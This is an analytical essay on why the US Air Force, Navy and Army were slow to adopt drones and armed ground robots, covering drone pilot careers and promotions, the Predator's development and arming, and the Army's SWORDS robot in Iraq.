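Defenders of the Air Force's approach say that pilots brought a century of safety practice with them. *Culture and Drones*, an Inside Unmanned Systems column by someone who worked with Predators before and after the September 2001 attacks, credits General Ron Keys, a fighter pilot. Keys stopped treating the Predator as expendable and had its accidents investigated like those of crewed aircraft. According to the column, the Predator's accident rate fell from nine times the F-16's to about the same level in roughly a year.

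A sudden improvement of this size would be impressive, but the fleet was also gaining experience quickly in those years, which would have lowered the rate anyway. Checklists, careful maintenance and thorough investigations also don't require a qualified pilot at the controls. Similar investigations had discouraged captains from flying the Navy's DASH, but the Predator's crews flew every day during a war, so stricter rules were less likely to reduce their practice.

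Studies of human error do little to support the defenders' case. Before 2010 the Air Force used only pilots from crewed aircraft to fly its drones. One of the studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review found human factors in 79 percent of Air Force drone accidents from 1993 to 2003, mostly involving Predators. A later one found human error in 42 percent of serious Predator and Reaper accidents from 2004 to 2012. The studies used different samples and definitions, so the decline may not be real, but many mistakes clearly happened despite pilot training.

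Some of a pilot's skill may not carry over to a drone. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots learn to sense an approaching stall partly from sound, vibration and movement, but a drone pilot has none of these cues. In June 2016 a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper at 8,500 feet without noticing that the autopilot's minimum altitude was 9,000. When the aircraft began to climb, the pilot assumed something was wrong and used a command that switched off the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then missed the stall warnings, and the Reaper spiraled into the ground. Better training might have prevented this crash, but so might a system that made the protection harder to switch off.

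Accident rates don't measure judgment about when to fire. The Army allowed enlisted soldiers to operate armed Gray Eagles, as it had long allowed them to fire other weapons, while the Air Force reserved its armed drones for officers. A useful comparison of their judgment would be based on mistaken strikes under similar conditions, and the type of landing system would not affect it.

### Promotions before and after 2013

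The way the Air Force chose drone pilots hurt their careers. As demand grew, it filled drone squadrons with people who hadn't volunteered and pilots who were medically unfit for the cockpit. One Predator commander complained of getting the "sick, lame, or lazy". In 2008 General Norton Schwartz, the new chief of staff, admitted that the service's policies had turned the drone force into a "leper colony". Schwartz, the first chief without a background in fighters or bombers, ordered a separate career field, 18X, in October 2010 for officers who would fly only drones.

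In June 2011 Gates ordered the Air Force to give drone officers more opportunities to reach senior posts and said that generals from this group were "critical to our institutional goals". Two leading senators, Harry Reid and Carl Levin, asked for an investigation in September 2012. Congress then passed a law requiring the Air Force, by June 2013, to explain the low promotion rates and present a plan to raise them.

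GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) gives the percentage of eligible officers promoted by each board. The table averages these percentages, counting every board equally. "Mobility" pilots fly transports and tankers.

| Pilots | To major, 2006–2012 | To major, 2014–2017 | To lieutenant colonel, 2006–2012 | To lieutenant colonel, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 97% | 98% | 82% | 83% |
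| Bomber | 93% | 96% | 79% | 76% |
| Mobility | 92% | 93% | 73% | 71% |
| Drone | 86% | 93% | 54% | 75% |

GAO concluded that drone pilots' promotion rates had been generally similar to other pilots' since 2013. That's fair on average, but fighter pilots' rates were 7 to 10 percentage points higher than drone pilots' on every lieutenant colonel board from 2013 to 2017.

The low promotion rates before 2013 don't prove that boards were biased against drone pilots, because a fair board would also have promoted fewer of them. Air Force officials told GAO that commanders had generally sent their less competitive pilots to fly drones, and Air Force documents noted that these pilots tended to score lower on flight-safety evaluations. But that choice also reflects how little commanders valued the work, and the resulting low promotion rates gave good pilots another reason to avoid it.

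Officials credited the improvement mostly to the 18X field, which they said had produced stronger candidates. This can't fully explain it, because officers who joined the field straight from training in 2010 were too junior to be lieutenant colonels by 2013. Officers are normally considered for promotion to major only after about nine years. Many of those promoted in those years were probably crewed-aircraft pilots who had moved to drones permanently. The rates also rose soon after the pressure from Gates and Congress, though GAO doesn't report any change in what promotion boards were told to look for.

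The improvement did not extend to promotions to colonel. In 2016 one of the five eligible drone pilots made colonel, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots. Fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible in any year, so a single decision could change the rate a great deal. The shortage of staff jobs, which prepare officers for senior command, is better evidence of a lasting disadvantage. In 2018 the Air Force had 83 such jobs for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots. Relative to the number of pilots needed in each field, fighter pilots had more than twice as many. Officials said the drone field was too new to have more.

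In 2026 the first officers to enter the 18X drone pilot field have about 16 years of service. A career chart in Spinetta's article shows officers typically facing the selection board for brigadier general around their 24th year, so the first generals to have flown only drones may not appear until about 2034. Officers who switched from crewed aircraft could become generals sooner. If Stephen Rosen is right that new ways of fighting advance as their officers rise, Schwartz's reform will take more than 20 years to have its full effect.

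### Too few pilots, and who else could fly

By the time promotions improved, the Air Force was struggling to keep its drone pilots. *Grounding the RPA Force*, a research paper by an Air Force major (Washuk 2016), describes crews working 13-hour shifts, often six days a week. Washuk writes that the force had 85 percent of the pilots it needed in 2014 and 62 percent in 2015. That year the Air Force cut its round-the-clock drone patrols from 65 to 60, raised pay and enlarged its training program.

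The shortage continued into fiscal year 2019, when the Air Force had filled 1,320 of its 1,652 authorized drone pilot positions, or 80 percent, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). Low status probably drove some pilots out, but commanders' demand for drones had also grown faster than the Air Force could train people. The Air Force was also short about 520 fighter pilots in September 2015, even though fighter pilots did not have low status.

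Enlisted airmen were an obvious source of more pilots, since the Army already used enlisted pilots. In 2015 the Air Force announced that it would train some to fly the Global Hawk, and in the defense law for 2017 Congress told it to use enlisted pilots more widely. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers writing around 2017 in the Army War College's War Room, said the Air Force had interpreted this instruction narrowly by opening only the Global Hawk to them. The Air Force expected to have 100 enlisted pilots by 2020.

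The Global Hawk is unarmed and flies itself along a route that its operator sets. Its units already had more officer pilots than they needed, so allowing enlisted pilots to fly it did little for the shortage. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's head of intelligence, argued that the bottleneck was a lack of instructors, which more trainees wouldn't have fixed, at least at first. If he was right, it was odd to start with an aircraft that had pilots to spare. The choice makes more sense if the Air Force wanted to test enlisted pilots where they would change the least.

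### Pilots, operators and a medal

The name "remotely piloted aircraft" became part of the same argument. Scharre thinks that the Air Force insisted on it because flying is central to its officers' identity, and that it makes it harder to imagine one person directing a large group of drones. But drone crews also had reasons to like the name. David Blair, who flew Predators and AC-130 gunships, and Nick Helms, who flew Reapers and F-16s, made the crews' case in 2014 in *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First*. They distinguished an operator, who uses an aircraft to carry out a task, from an aviator, who understands what else it could do. They wanted drone crews to have the authority and trust that other aviators had, and did not object to automation or to one crew controlling several aircraft.

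Washuk reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that putting drone crews in the same category as cockpit pilots had encouraged others to see them as inferior pilots. He proposed a new name for the career field. Both sides wanted higher status for drone crews, so the Air Force's preferred name isn't good evidence of hostility to drones. The name may still have encouraged the service to design the job around a pilot with a control stick.

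A medal caused a much more public dispute. In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary actions that directly affected combat, including those by drone crews and cyber specialists far from the fighting. It was to rank above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. Veterans' groups and many members of Congress objected to ranking it above medals for people who had faced danger or been wounded. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it in April before anyone had received it. In 2016 the Pentagon introduced a small letter R, for "remote", to attach to certain existing medals.

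Critics objected mainly to the medal's rank, and many of them weren't pilots. Their objection shows that the low standing of drone crews came partly from a belief, common well beyond the Air Force, that honor in war depends on personal risk. People don't apply that belief very consistently, since soldiers can earn a Bronze Star for good service in a war zone without fighting. Still, changing the Air Force's promotion rules would not have removed the belief.

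### Naval aviators and the Stingray

The Navy now faces similar questions with the MQ-25 Stingray. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that naval aviators' identity rests on physically flying an aircraft, and compares them with the sailing officers who resisted steam. In 1869 a board led by sailing officers condemned the steamship *Wampanoag* and similar ships as "scarcely more than naval trash". The *Wampanoag* had handled well in bad-weather trials and reached 16 knots, a world record. Ignoring good trial results is one of the stronger signs of resistance, but the behavior of sailing officers is weak evidence about pilots.

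The article also attributes the failure of the DASH drone to pilots' identity. That explanation is too simple, because the drone's controls were unreliable and its crews had too little practice. The article's example of naval flight officers, who navigate and operate an aircraft's weapons and sensors, is more useful. In the 1960s the Navy didn't let them command squadrons because they didn't fly the aircraft. It later dropped the restriction, which shows that a rule favoring pilots can change without pilots losing their status.

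The Navy has created a new group of warrant officers to operate the Stingray. Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between enlisted sailors and most officers, and the first of this group finished officer training in January 2022. As in the Army, they direct an aircraft that largely flies itself, and the 2026 test flights worked this way. Specialists who stay with one aircraft for years should become very good at operating it, and the Navy doesn't have to reassign reluctant pilots from crewed aircraft. But warrant officers don't normally become admirals, so people who made their careers in crewed aircraft will probably still make the decisions about the next carrier drone.

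## How rivals and civilian leaders forced adoption: the Predator

The Air Force hadn't started the Predator program, and it offered Predator pilots poor career prospects, yet by March 2011 it had taken delivery of 268 of the aircraft. The CIA and Pentagon civilians got the Predator flying, and Defense Secretary Gates later pressed the Air Force to send many more to Iraq and Afghanistan. But generals who had been fighter pilots won the drone for the Air Force and then armed it.

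DeVore (2020), in *Reluctant innovators?*, plays down the generals' part. He argues that the pilots who ran the Air Force and naval aviation never chose to put drones ahead of crewed aircraft, and that politicians knew too little about the technology to force them to. In his view, the pilots adopted drones because they faced competition from the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface-ship officers. This extends Owen Cote's argument about rival services to agencies outside the military. If DeVore is right, a rival should have been active each time the Air Force moved forward with drones.

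### A drone for Bosnia

The Predator descended from Amber, a drone that could stay in the air for more than 30 hours. The engineer Abraham Karem developed Amber in the 1980s with money from DARPA. The Pentagon cancelled it, Karem's company went bankrupt, and General Atomics, a California contractor, bought the design. General Atomics had a version called the GNAT 750 by the time James Woolsey became director of the CIA in February 1993.

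Woolsey wanted to watch the war in Bosnia, which American satellites could cover for only a few minutes a day. The Pentagon's joint drone office told him that a suitable drone would take more than a year and cost at least $100 million. After the meeting, a CIA engineer who was also a pilot stayed behind and told him her team could do it much sooner. Strickland, in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*, calls her Jane and reports that her own manager was the idea's fiercest opponent. Strickland was Woolsey's staff officer for the project, so he isn't neutral, but he is open about the agency's divisions. When one of the two GNATs crashed in the California desert, some managers wanted to slow down. Woolsey refused, and the CIA had a GNAT over Bosnia in about six months.

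A crewed plane relayed the drone's video, and Woolsey watched from his office in Virginia as people crossed a bridge in Mostar. By Strickland's account, these first flights produced only modest intelligence. But they showed that the Pentagon's estimate had been far too high. DeVore suggests that agencies like the CIA adopt some technologies faster because they have fewer layers of management. Here, though, a layer of CIA management nearly stopped the project, which went ahead because the director already liked drones.

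General Atomics then enlarged the GNAT and added a satellite link, which let a crew control it from far beyond the horizon. The new aircraft, the Predator, first flew on 3 July 1994. The Pentagon paid for it through a new kind of program meant to produce technology quickly, without the formal requirement that normally comes first. The Navy-led joint drone office ran the program with money from the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, which reformers in Congress and the Pentagon had set up because they were frustrated with the services' failure to field drones. As with the Lightning Bug, no service had to ask for the Predator or give up anything to pay for it.

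The Predator went to the Balkans in 1995. That June, a Serbian missile shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia. General Michael Ryan commanded NATO's air forces in the region during the bombing campaign that followed. He used drones instead of crewed planes whenever he could, according to Grissom, Lee and Mueller's *Innovation in the United States Air Force* (2016), a RAND study for the Air Force. Ryan became the Air Force's chief of staff two years later.

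### The Air Force takes over

Soon after General Ronald Fogleman became Air Force chief of staff in October 1994, the head of the reconnaissance office told him that the Pentagon wanted a service to take over the Predator. Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011), published by the Air Force Association's research institute, quotes Fogleman's memory of the competition: "The Army wanted it, but they weren't passionate about it." He added that the Air Force hadn't looked at it in much detail.

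Fogleman wanted the Predator because the Air Force was running out of reconnaissance aircraft. The last RF-4s, the reconnaissance jets he had led to their targets in Vietnam, were about to retire, and the service had little of its own to replace them. During the 1991 Gulf War, it was so far behind in drones that it borrowed many from the Navy, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Clash of the UAV Tribes*. In July 1995, before the Pentagon had chosen a service to operate the Predator, Fogleman formed a Predator squadron in Nevada and named it after an RF-4 unit he had flown with.

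The council of senior officers that reviewed requirements recommended that December that the Air Force get the Predator. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry put the Air Force in charge of flying it but left its development with the Navy. Fogleman wanted the Air Force to control both. He sent a colonel, James Clark, to inspect the operation in Bosnia, and Clark's report strengthened his case. Representative Jerry Lewis, a California Republican who had backed the Predator from the start, pressed for a full transfer in 1997. Congress then abolished the reconnaissance office and returned drones to the services, and in 1998 the Air Force took full control. It assigned further development to Big Safari, the office that had modified the first Lightning Bugs.

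The Army was therefore a rival, though a weak one by Fogleman's account. It may still have hurried him, since he had little other reason to form a squadron before the decision. Carl Builder had already written in 1994 that aviators accepted robots because "neighbors had eagerly bid for their ownership" (quoted in Byrnes 2015, *Dark Horizon*). But the retirement of the RF-4 would have given Fogleman a reason to want the Predator even without Army interest, so competition probably better explains why he moved quickly than why he wanted the aircraft.

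### A laser for Kosovo

During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, most allied planes stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles. Predators could fly beneath the clouds and find vehicles, but the pilots who were supposed to bomb those vehicles couldn't see the drones' video, so controllers in Italy had to describe the scene by radio. A pilot told to look for a tank in some woods near a dirt road could see dozens of woods and dirt roads.

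General John Jumper, the Air Force's commander in Europe, suggested fitting the Predator with a laser to mark targets for guided bombs. The House of Representatives had voted $10 million for a similar experiment in 1996, but Pentagon officials objected and Congress dropped it. This time Ryan, as chief of staff, approved the idea, and on 14 April the Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to carry it out. Big Safari found a suitable laser turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters, and flew the first full test on 4 May, a day early. The drone's front landing gear collapsed afterwards and the turret hit the runway, but on 12 May a second Predator marked targets for four real bombs, three of which hit.

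Air Combat Command, which had replaced Tactical Air Command in 1992 and ran both the fighters and the Predators, refused to operate the new version. Its squadron commander objected that the aircraft had no approved technical manuals, and headquarters staff said they had no money for the laser. Big Safari borrowed crews and flew the drones itself. On 2 June one crew tracked a Serbian military vehicle until it entered a building, then marked the building for an A-10, which bombed it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

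After the war, Air Combat Command removed the lasers and put them in storage because they weren't an official requirement and added unplanned costs. Refusing to fly without manuals was a reasonable safety decision, particularly for an aircraft as unreliable as the early Predator. Storing working equipment after a successful trial is harder to defend, although the success was small, with only one building bombed.

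### The Hellfire

Jumper took over Air Combat Command in February 2000, asked what had become of the lasers and was furious at the answer. The next month Major General Michael Kostelnik, who ran the Air Force's weapons center in Florida, brought him a proposal to arm the Predator. Kostelnik was developing a 250-pound guided bomb but had found little support, because others in the service didn't want to fund it with money meant for aircraft. He hoped a demonstration on the Predator would win the bomb support. General Atomics had already built attachment points for weapons into the drone's wings.

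Jumper approved the idea as long as it needed no new money, and on 1 May his command announced that it would arm the Predator. His own requirements staff objected to the cost. Big Safari thought Kostelnik had chosen the wrong weapon, because his bomb was six or seven years from production. It preferred the Hellfire, a laser-guided antitank missile that weighed only 100 pounds. The Army already had thousands of them.

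The original plan was to test a weapon in May 2001 and have an armed Predator ready for combat by 2004. In July 2000, Jumper gave Big Safari $3 million and asked for a first launch in about three months and a usable weapon in about nine. That spring, the White House and the CIA had begun asking for Predators to look for Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, and Grissom and colleagues think this pressure may explain the faster schedule.

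Jumper denied that outsiders had started the project. "We were doing this for the Air Force, not for anybody else," he said later. The dates support him, since he had asked about the lasers in February and Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, did not formally propose the Afghan flights until 25 April. Outside pressure could still have sped up the project.

The engineers' first worry was that the missile's exhaust, which reached about 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit, would damage the drone or throw it into a spin. They calculated that the missile would be 16 feet beyond the Predator's nose within a quarter of a second, too soon for the exhaust to do much harm. Legal questions took longer to settle. Air Force lawyers stopped hands-on work for ten days until congressional leaders approved the project. A Pentagon panel then had to decide whether an armed Predator was a ground-launched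 cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union had banned. Until it ruled, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so they took off the wings, laid them on sawhorses and tested the wiring there. The panel cleared the Predator on 22 December.

On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad in the California desert and fired an unarmed Hellfire into a tank three miles away. The team first launched a missile in flight on 16 February, and a live missile hit its target five days later. By the end of May the team was firing from 15,000 feet, the Predator's normal altitude. But the Hellfire's warhead was designed to pierce armor. When the team fired at a copy of bin Laden's house that the CIA had paid for, the missile went through the wall and into the ground, and it probably wouldn't have killed anyone who wasn't very close. The team asked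 Army experts how to make the warhead throw out fragments instead.

### Who would pay and who would fire

The CIA and the Pentagon were already arguing about money in 2000, when the Afghan flights still used unarmed drones. The White House finally imposed a cost split, and the CIA agreed to contribute $2 million to a 60-day trial. Ryan asked both Air Combat Command and the Air Force's operations staff to run the flights, and both declined because of the technical risks. Jumper led Air Combat Command by then, so even he didn't always push the Predator forward. Ryan turned instead to Colonel Ed Boyle, an intelligence officer in Europe, who formed a special unit. The unit launched the drones from Uzbekistan and flew them from Germany by satellite.

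The 9/11 Commission counted ten of the Predator's 15 trial missions as successes. On two missions, the camera showed a tall man in white at a compound near Kandahar, and analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. The United States could have fired cruise missiles from submarines, but bin Laden might have left before they arrived. President Clinton's national security adviser wanted evidence that bin Laden would stay there.

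An armed Predator would solve that problem, but in 2001 neither the CIA nor the Pentagon wanted full responsibility for it. Each aircraft cost about $3 million, and Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz said the CIA should pay for any it lost. The CIA disagreed. Its director, George Tenet, also asked who would give the order and who would take the shot. When two senior colleagues said they would be happy to pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority. The Pentagon worried about killing someone outside a war zone.

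On 11 July Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, ordered them to have Predators ready by 1 September and to agree on costs by 1 August. They missed the August deadline, and officials were still arguing at a cabinet-level meeting on 4 September.

The CIA competed with the Pentagon in 1993, when it flew a drone that the Pentagon said would take more than a year. In 2001 each wanted the other to pay for the armed Predator and take responsibility for firing it, which is nearly the opposite of the rivalry DeVore describes. The 9/11 Commission concluded that these debates did little to speed up or delay the armed Predator, because officers and engineers were doing the work. This is compatible with Grissom and colleagues' view that outside pressure sped up the work, since they mainly discuss the previous summer.

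They also argue that the Air Force might have armed the Predator before September 2001, perhaps in 1998, if its leaders had connected their own trouble with moving targets to the hunt for bin Laden. Air Combat Command's reluctance certainly cost time, but 1998 seems optimistic. The Air Force gained full control of the drone only that year and would have faced the same legal reviews. Officials might also have been slow to permit the use of an earlier weapon, given how little they had agreed on by September 2001.

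### Afghanistan

Three days after the September attacks, a team led by Big Safari was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. Other members flew the drones from a control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia, because White House officials were uneasy about launching strikes from Germany. The signals crossed the Atlantic by cable and reached the aircraft by satellite. On 7 October, the first night of the war, a crew flying a Predator for the CIA followed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, from his home in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, the American commander, ordered a shot. It destroyed a vehicle and killed two or so men, apparently Omar's bodyguards, but Omar escaped.

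The Pentagon's testing office reported that the Predator had not been "operationally effective or suitable" in its trials the year before. That verdict might have ended an ordinary program, but senior officials had now seen the drone's pictures for themselves. Before the war, the Air Force had asked for six new Predators in the 2002 budget to replace losses. It bought 16 that year and asked for another 22 in the next. In December 2001 Jumper, who had become chief of staff five days before the attacks, agreed to a request from Franks's command to fit Hellfires to every Predator. Congress also routinely added money for more Predators, notes Lee, who attributes the program's uneven progress to competing norms inside the Air Force.

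Soldiers soon had their own reasons to want the drone. That December Christopher Manuel, an Army Special Forces warrant officer home for the holidays, visited Big Safari's offices in Ohio and asked whether troops on the ground could see the Predator's video. Within weeks engineers had a shoebox-sized receiver ready for testing, and Manuel took it to Afghanistan in February 2002. On one raid he used it to warn of two possible ambushes and to stop troops from firing on fleeing people who he could see were women and children. The manufacturer later supplied 147 improved receivers, and by 2011 troops were using thousands of later models. The Predator had gained the support that the Lightning Bug lacked in the 1970s, though much of it came from outside the Air Force.

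The war that followed the September 11 attacks explains only part of the Predator's success. It clearly increased the number of Predators, but the Air Force had already taken over the aircraft and fired Hellfire missiles from it in peacetime. Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, treats the drone's rise as a long process that began well before 2001 and asks how far the attacks created an opportunity for it.

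### The bid for everyone's larger drones

By 2005 the Army was a much stronger competitor than it had been in 1995. That year it flew more drone hours than the Air Force for the first time, according to Air Force Magazine's *Smashing the UAV Stovepipe*. It was also planning to buy its own version of the Predator, later named the Gray Eagle. The same year, the Air Force asked to become "executive agent" for the larger drones, which meant it would manage how they were developed and bought for all the services. The Joint Staff refused in July and set up a joint center to coordinate the services' work.

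General Michael Moseley, Jumper's successor, tried again on 5 March 2007, proposing that the Air Force take charge of all drones designed to fly at or above 3,500 feet, including the Army's new aircraft and a Navy relative of the Global Hawk. The Air Force promised that merging similar programs would save about $1.7 billion. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Drone War* (2007), it also argued that an Army division with its own drones would keep using them even when another division needed them more.

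Brigadier General Stephen Mundt, the Army's director of aviation, replied that his helicopters also flew above 3,500 feet and that this didn't make them the Air Force's. He said commanders who now had their own Shadow drones would have to compete for the same coverage. The head of the Navy also opposed the plan, but the admiral in charge of forces in the Pacific and the Marine general who ran Strategic Command supported it. Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England rejected the plan that September and instead created a task force to coordinate drone programs.

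Moseley's bid is DeVore's best evidence from these years because it resulted directly from the overlap between the Predator and the Army's version. The bid also shows that a service could want control of drones without wanting more of them, since it would have given the Air Force authority over the Army's purchases whether or not the Air Force sent another Predator to Iraq.

### Gates and the growth in patrols

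Commanders measured the supply of Predators in continuous patrols. Each patrol keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, which requires several aircraft and crews. In May 2007, the commander of the Air Force's special operations forces said that he needed 30 patrols in the Middle East and Central Asia, and that the military was struggling to provide half that number.

On 21 April 2008 Gates told officers at the Air Force's university in Alabama that getting more surveillance aircraft into the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He blamed people stuck in old ways of doing business, though he acknowledged that the supply had doubled in recent months. In the same speech he complained about the Air Force's refusal to pay for a pilotless aircraft in 1992. He also set up a task force to find more surveillance aircraft and crews quickly, so getting them no longer depended on the Air Force's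 normal planning.

On 5 June Gates removed Moseley and Michael Wynne, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force. The official reason was the Air Force's poor control of nuclear weapons. In August 2007 a bomber had carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without the crew's knowledge. The military had also shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan by mistake. These failures were serious enough to cost both men their jobs, so their removal is weak evidence that Gates was punishing them for resisting drones. Some people suspected that the failures were a pretext, because both men had disagreed with Gates about drones and about how many F-22 fighters to buy. Gates replaced Moseley with Norton Schwartz, who created the separate career field for drone pilots.

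The number of patrols rose much faster after 2007 than before. The figures for 2001 and 2007 and the plan for 2010 come from Air Force Magazine.

| Year | Continuous patrols |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 6 |
| 2007 | 12 |
| 2010 | 21, as planned in 2007 |
| 2011 | 50, as planned in 2010 |
| 2015 | 65, then cut to 60 |

The Air Force added an average of one patrol a year from 2001 to 2007 and nearly seven a year from 2007 to 2015. In 2007 it planned to add three a year. Gates was not the only cause of the difference, because aircraft ordered before he arrived were still being delivered and the larger Reaper was entering service. But the Air Force had planned for less than half the rate it eventually achieved, which suggests that it had been holding back for reasons other than feasibility.

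### Rivals, champions and civilians

DeVore's argument best explains the beginning and end of this history. The CIA flew the first drone over Bosnia, and competition with the Army helps explain the 2007 bid and perhaps Fogleman's hurry in 1995. The argument is weaker at explaining the addition of the laser and the Hellfire, which turned the Predator from a surveillance aircraft into an armed one. No other organization was about to arm a Predator in 1999 or early 2000. Jumper acted because he had watched targets get away in Kosovo. The Navy's surface officers, the third rival on DeVore's list, had wanted the Pioneer for their battleships but had little to do with these decisions.

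His description of the Air Force as an organization holds up better. Air Combat Command held back at nearly every step from the laser to the Hellfire. Fogleman, Ryan and Jumper had the rank to overrule or avoid it, and Big Safari was another office they could send the work to. Without such an office, even a chief of staff might have had to wait for a command that didn't want the job. Much of the evidence for the generals' role comes from interviews they gave years after the Predator had succeeded, but orders and messages from the time largely support their accounts. None of the three put drones ahead of fighters, and the Predator was cheap enough that they didn't have to.

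The claim that politicians can't compel a service is the weakest part of DeVore's case, and the cruise missile of the 1970s is a clear exception to it. Keane and Carr point out that the missile's technology developed alongside that of drones. The Air Force had wanted an unmanned decoy to help its bombers get past Soviet defenses. In 1973 Deputy Defense Secretary William Clements cancelled the decoy and had the Air Force use its technology for a long-range armed missile. In January 1977 he put that missile and the Navy's Tomahawk under one joint office, which made the services share engines and guidance systems. Clements didn't need a rival organization to show that the missile would work. The missile was also easier to impose than a drone, because existing bombers, ships and submarines could carry it and nobody had to fly it.

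Gates had a harder task because every new patrol needed crews, but he was asking for more of an aircraft that had already been used in war for years. Congress had no such aircraft to buy when it set its deep-strike goal in 2000. Politicians may not need much technical expertise to force a service to adopt a weapon that already works and that commanders are asking for. The Predator reached that point because Woolsey, and later Jumper, tried it before anyone could be sure it would work.

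## Distrust of armed machines: ground robots and the troops beside them

The Air Force used armed Predators in combat within eight months of first firing a missile from one in flight. The Army was much more cautious with SWORDS, a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun. A soldier drove the robot and fired the gun by remote control. The Army sent three of them to Iraq in the summer of 2007. Commanders kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and there is no record that they ever fired at an enemy. Yet soldiers in the same war relied on thousands of unarmed robots, including the model that SWORDS was based on.

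### A bomb-disposal robot with a gun

The idea came partly from soldiers who liked the Talon, a robot for disarming roadside bombs, and asked its maker, Foster-Miller, to put weapons on it. The company and the Army's Picatinny Arsenal did so in six months for about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. In January 2005 the Army planned to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring, at $200,000 each. An operator up to half a mile away would find a target on a video screen and press a button to fire.

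The robots didn't go that spring, and testing continued into 2006. The project's managers, Dean and Zecca (2006), presented the results at a conference that May in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*. The Army required 300 hours of reliable running, and two robots achieved 584 and 527. Radio interference sometimes blanked the video, but the testers found no safety problems. Soldiers also tried the robot at checkpoints, on searches and on perimeter guard.

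The Army then asked for safety changes. The engineers disabled firing on the move, because the gun's mount wasn't stabilized. They made the operator follow a set sequence to arm and fire the gun, and added a kill switch that worked beyond the robot's normal fighting range. Dean and Zecca expected combat units to start receiving SWORDS that summer, but it took another year.

### What moved, and when

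In April 2008 *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. Its reporter had heard Kevin Fahey, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programs, say at a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further and said a robot had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. Nothing in Fahey's quoted remarks supports that, and he had also confirmed that the robots never fired when they weren't supposed to.

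Fahey soon corrected the report of a withdrawal. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), from *Wired*'s defense blog Danger Room, quotes his email saying that SWORDS was "still deployed". *Popular Mechanics* then published a new article correcting the report, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*.

Foster-Miller called the whole story "an urban legend" but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, so the company duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the connections. In the third, testers ran the robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid backwards. That slope was about twice as steep as the steepest one in Dean and Zecca's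 results, so the slide is weak evidence of how the robot behaves in normal use.

It is still unclear whether the turret or the chassis moved before the robots went to Iraq. Stew Magnuson, who covered the same conference for *National Defense* magazine, reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Fahey said the turret had moved without a command. About a decade after the deployment, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left. If the movement happened in 2007, it came after the certification, and the company's list was incomplete.

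What happened next fits better with a moving chassis than with a faulty turret. The commander in Iraq ordered the robots used as stationary guns, and soldiers weighed them down with sandbags, which would not have helped with a faulty turret. The design also makes the most alarming version of the story unlikely. According to Dean and Zecca, the gun could turn only 30 degrees to either side, so it could not have pointed at soldiers behind it unless the whole robot turned.

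### No tactics without permission, no permission without tactics

Robert Quinn, who ran the Talon business at Foster-Miller, complained that a mobile weapon was pointless if it couldn't move. "Why not just put it on a tripod," he said. He described the Army's problem as "chicken or the egg". Senior leaders wouldn't let the robots go on patrol because they weren't sure it was safe. Without patrols, soldiers couldn't work out how far ahead of a squad the robot should travel, who should protect the operator, or what to do if the video froze. Without those answers, commanders had little basis for judging a patrol safe.

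The small number of robots made this worse, because units at home had too few to train with. The Army had authorized 80 more, but its acquisition office never asked for the money, and no one built them. At the 2005 price, they would have cost about $16 million.

The order to keep the robots stationary doesn't count as resistance, because the commander was responsible for the soldiers nearby and had reason to doubt the machine. The failure to pay for more robots is harder to excuse, since the Army could have used them to develop tactics on training ranges, with no enemy or civilians around. But Quinn had a financial interest in selling robots, and Fahey had a point when he said that the Army had rushed SWORDS to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering. Buying 80 robots with a flawed design would have made little sense, but buying a dozen improved ones for training might have been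 worthwhile.

Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, but adoption was still delayed. In 2010 a successor called MAARS fired its weapons in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia, with funding from a Marine Corps laboratory. According to Magnuson, it worked as intended, but several years later neither the Army nor the Marines had an established program to buy armed ground robots.

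### Why soldiers accepted the unarmed robots

About 500 Talon robots were in Iraq and Afghanistan by May 2006. By 2010 the military had deployed at least 6,000 ground robots there, mostly for scouting and bomb disposal, according to *Pandora's Box* (Shay 2010), a paper by an Army lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College.

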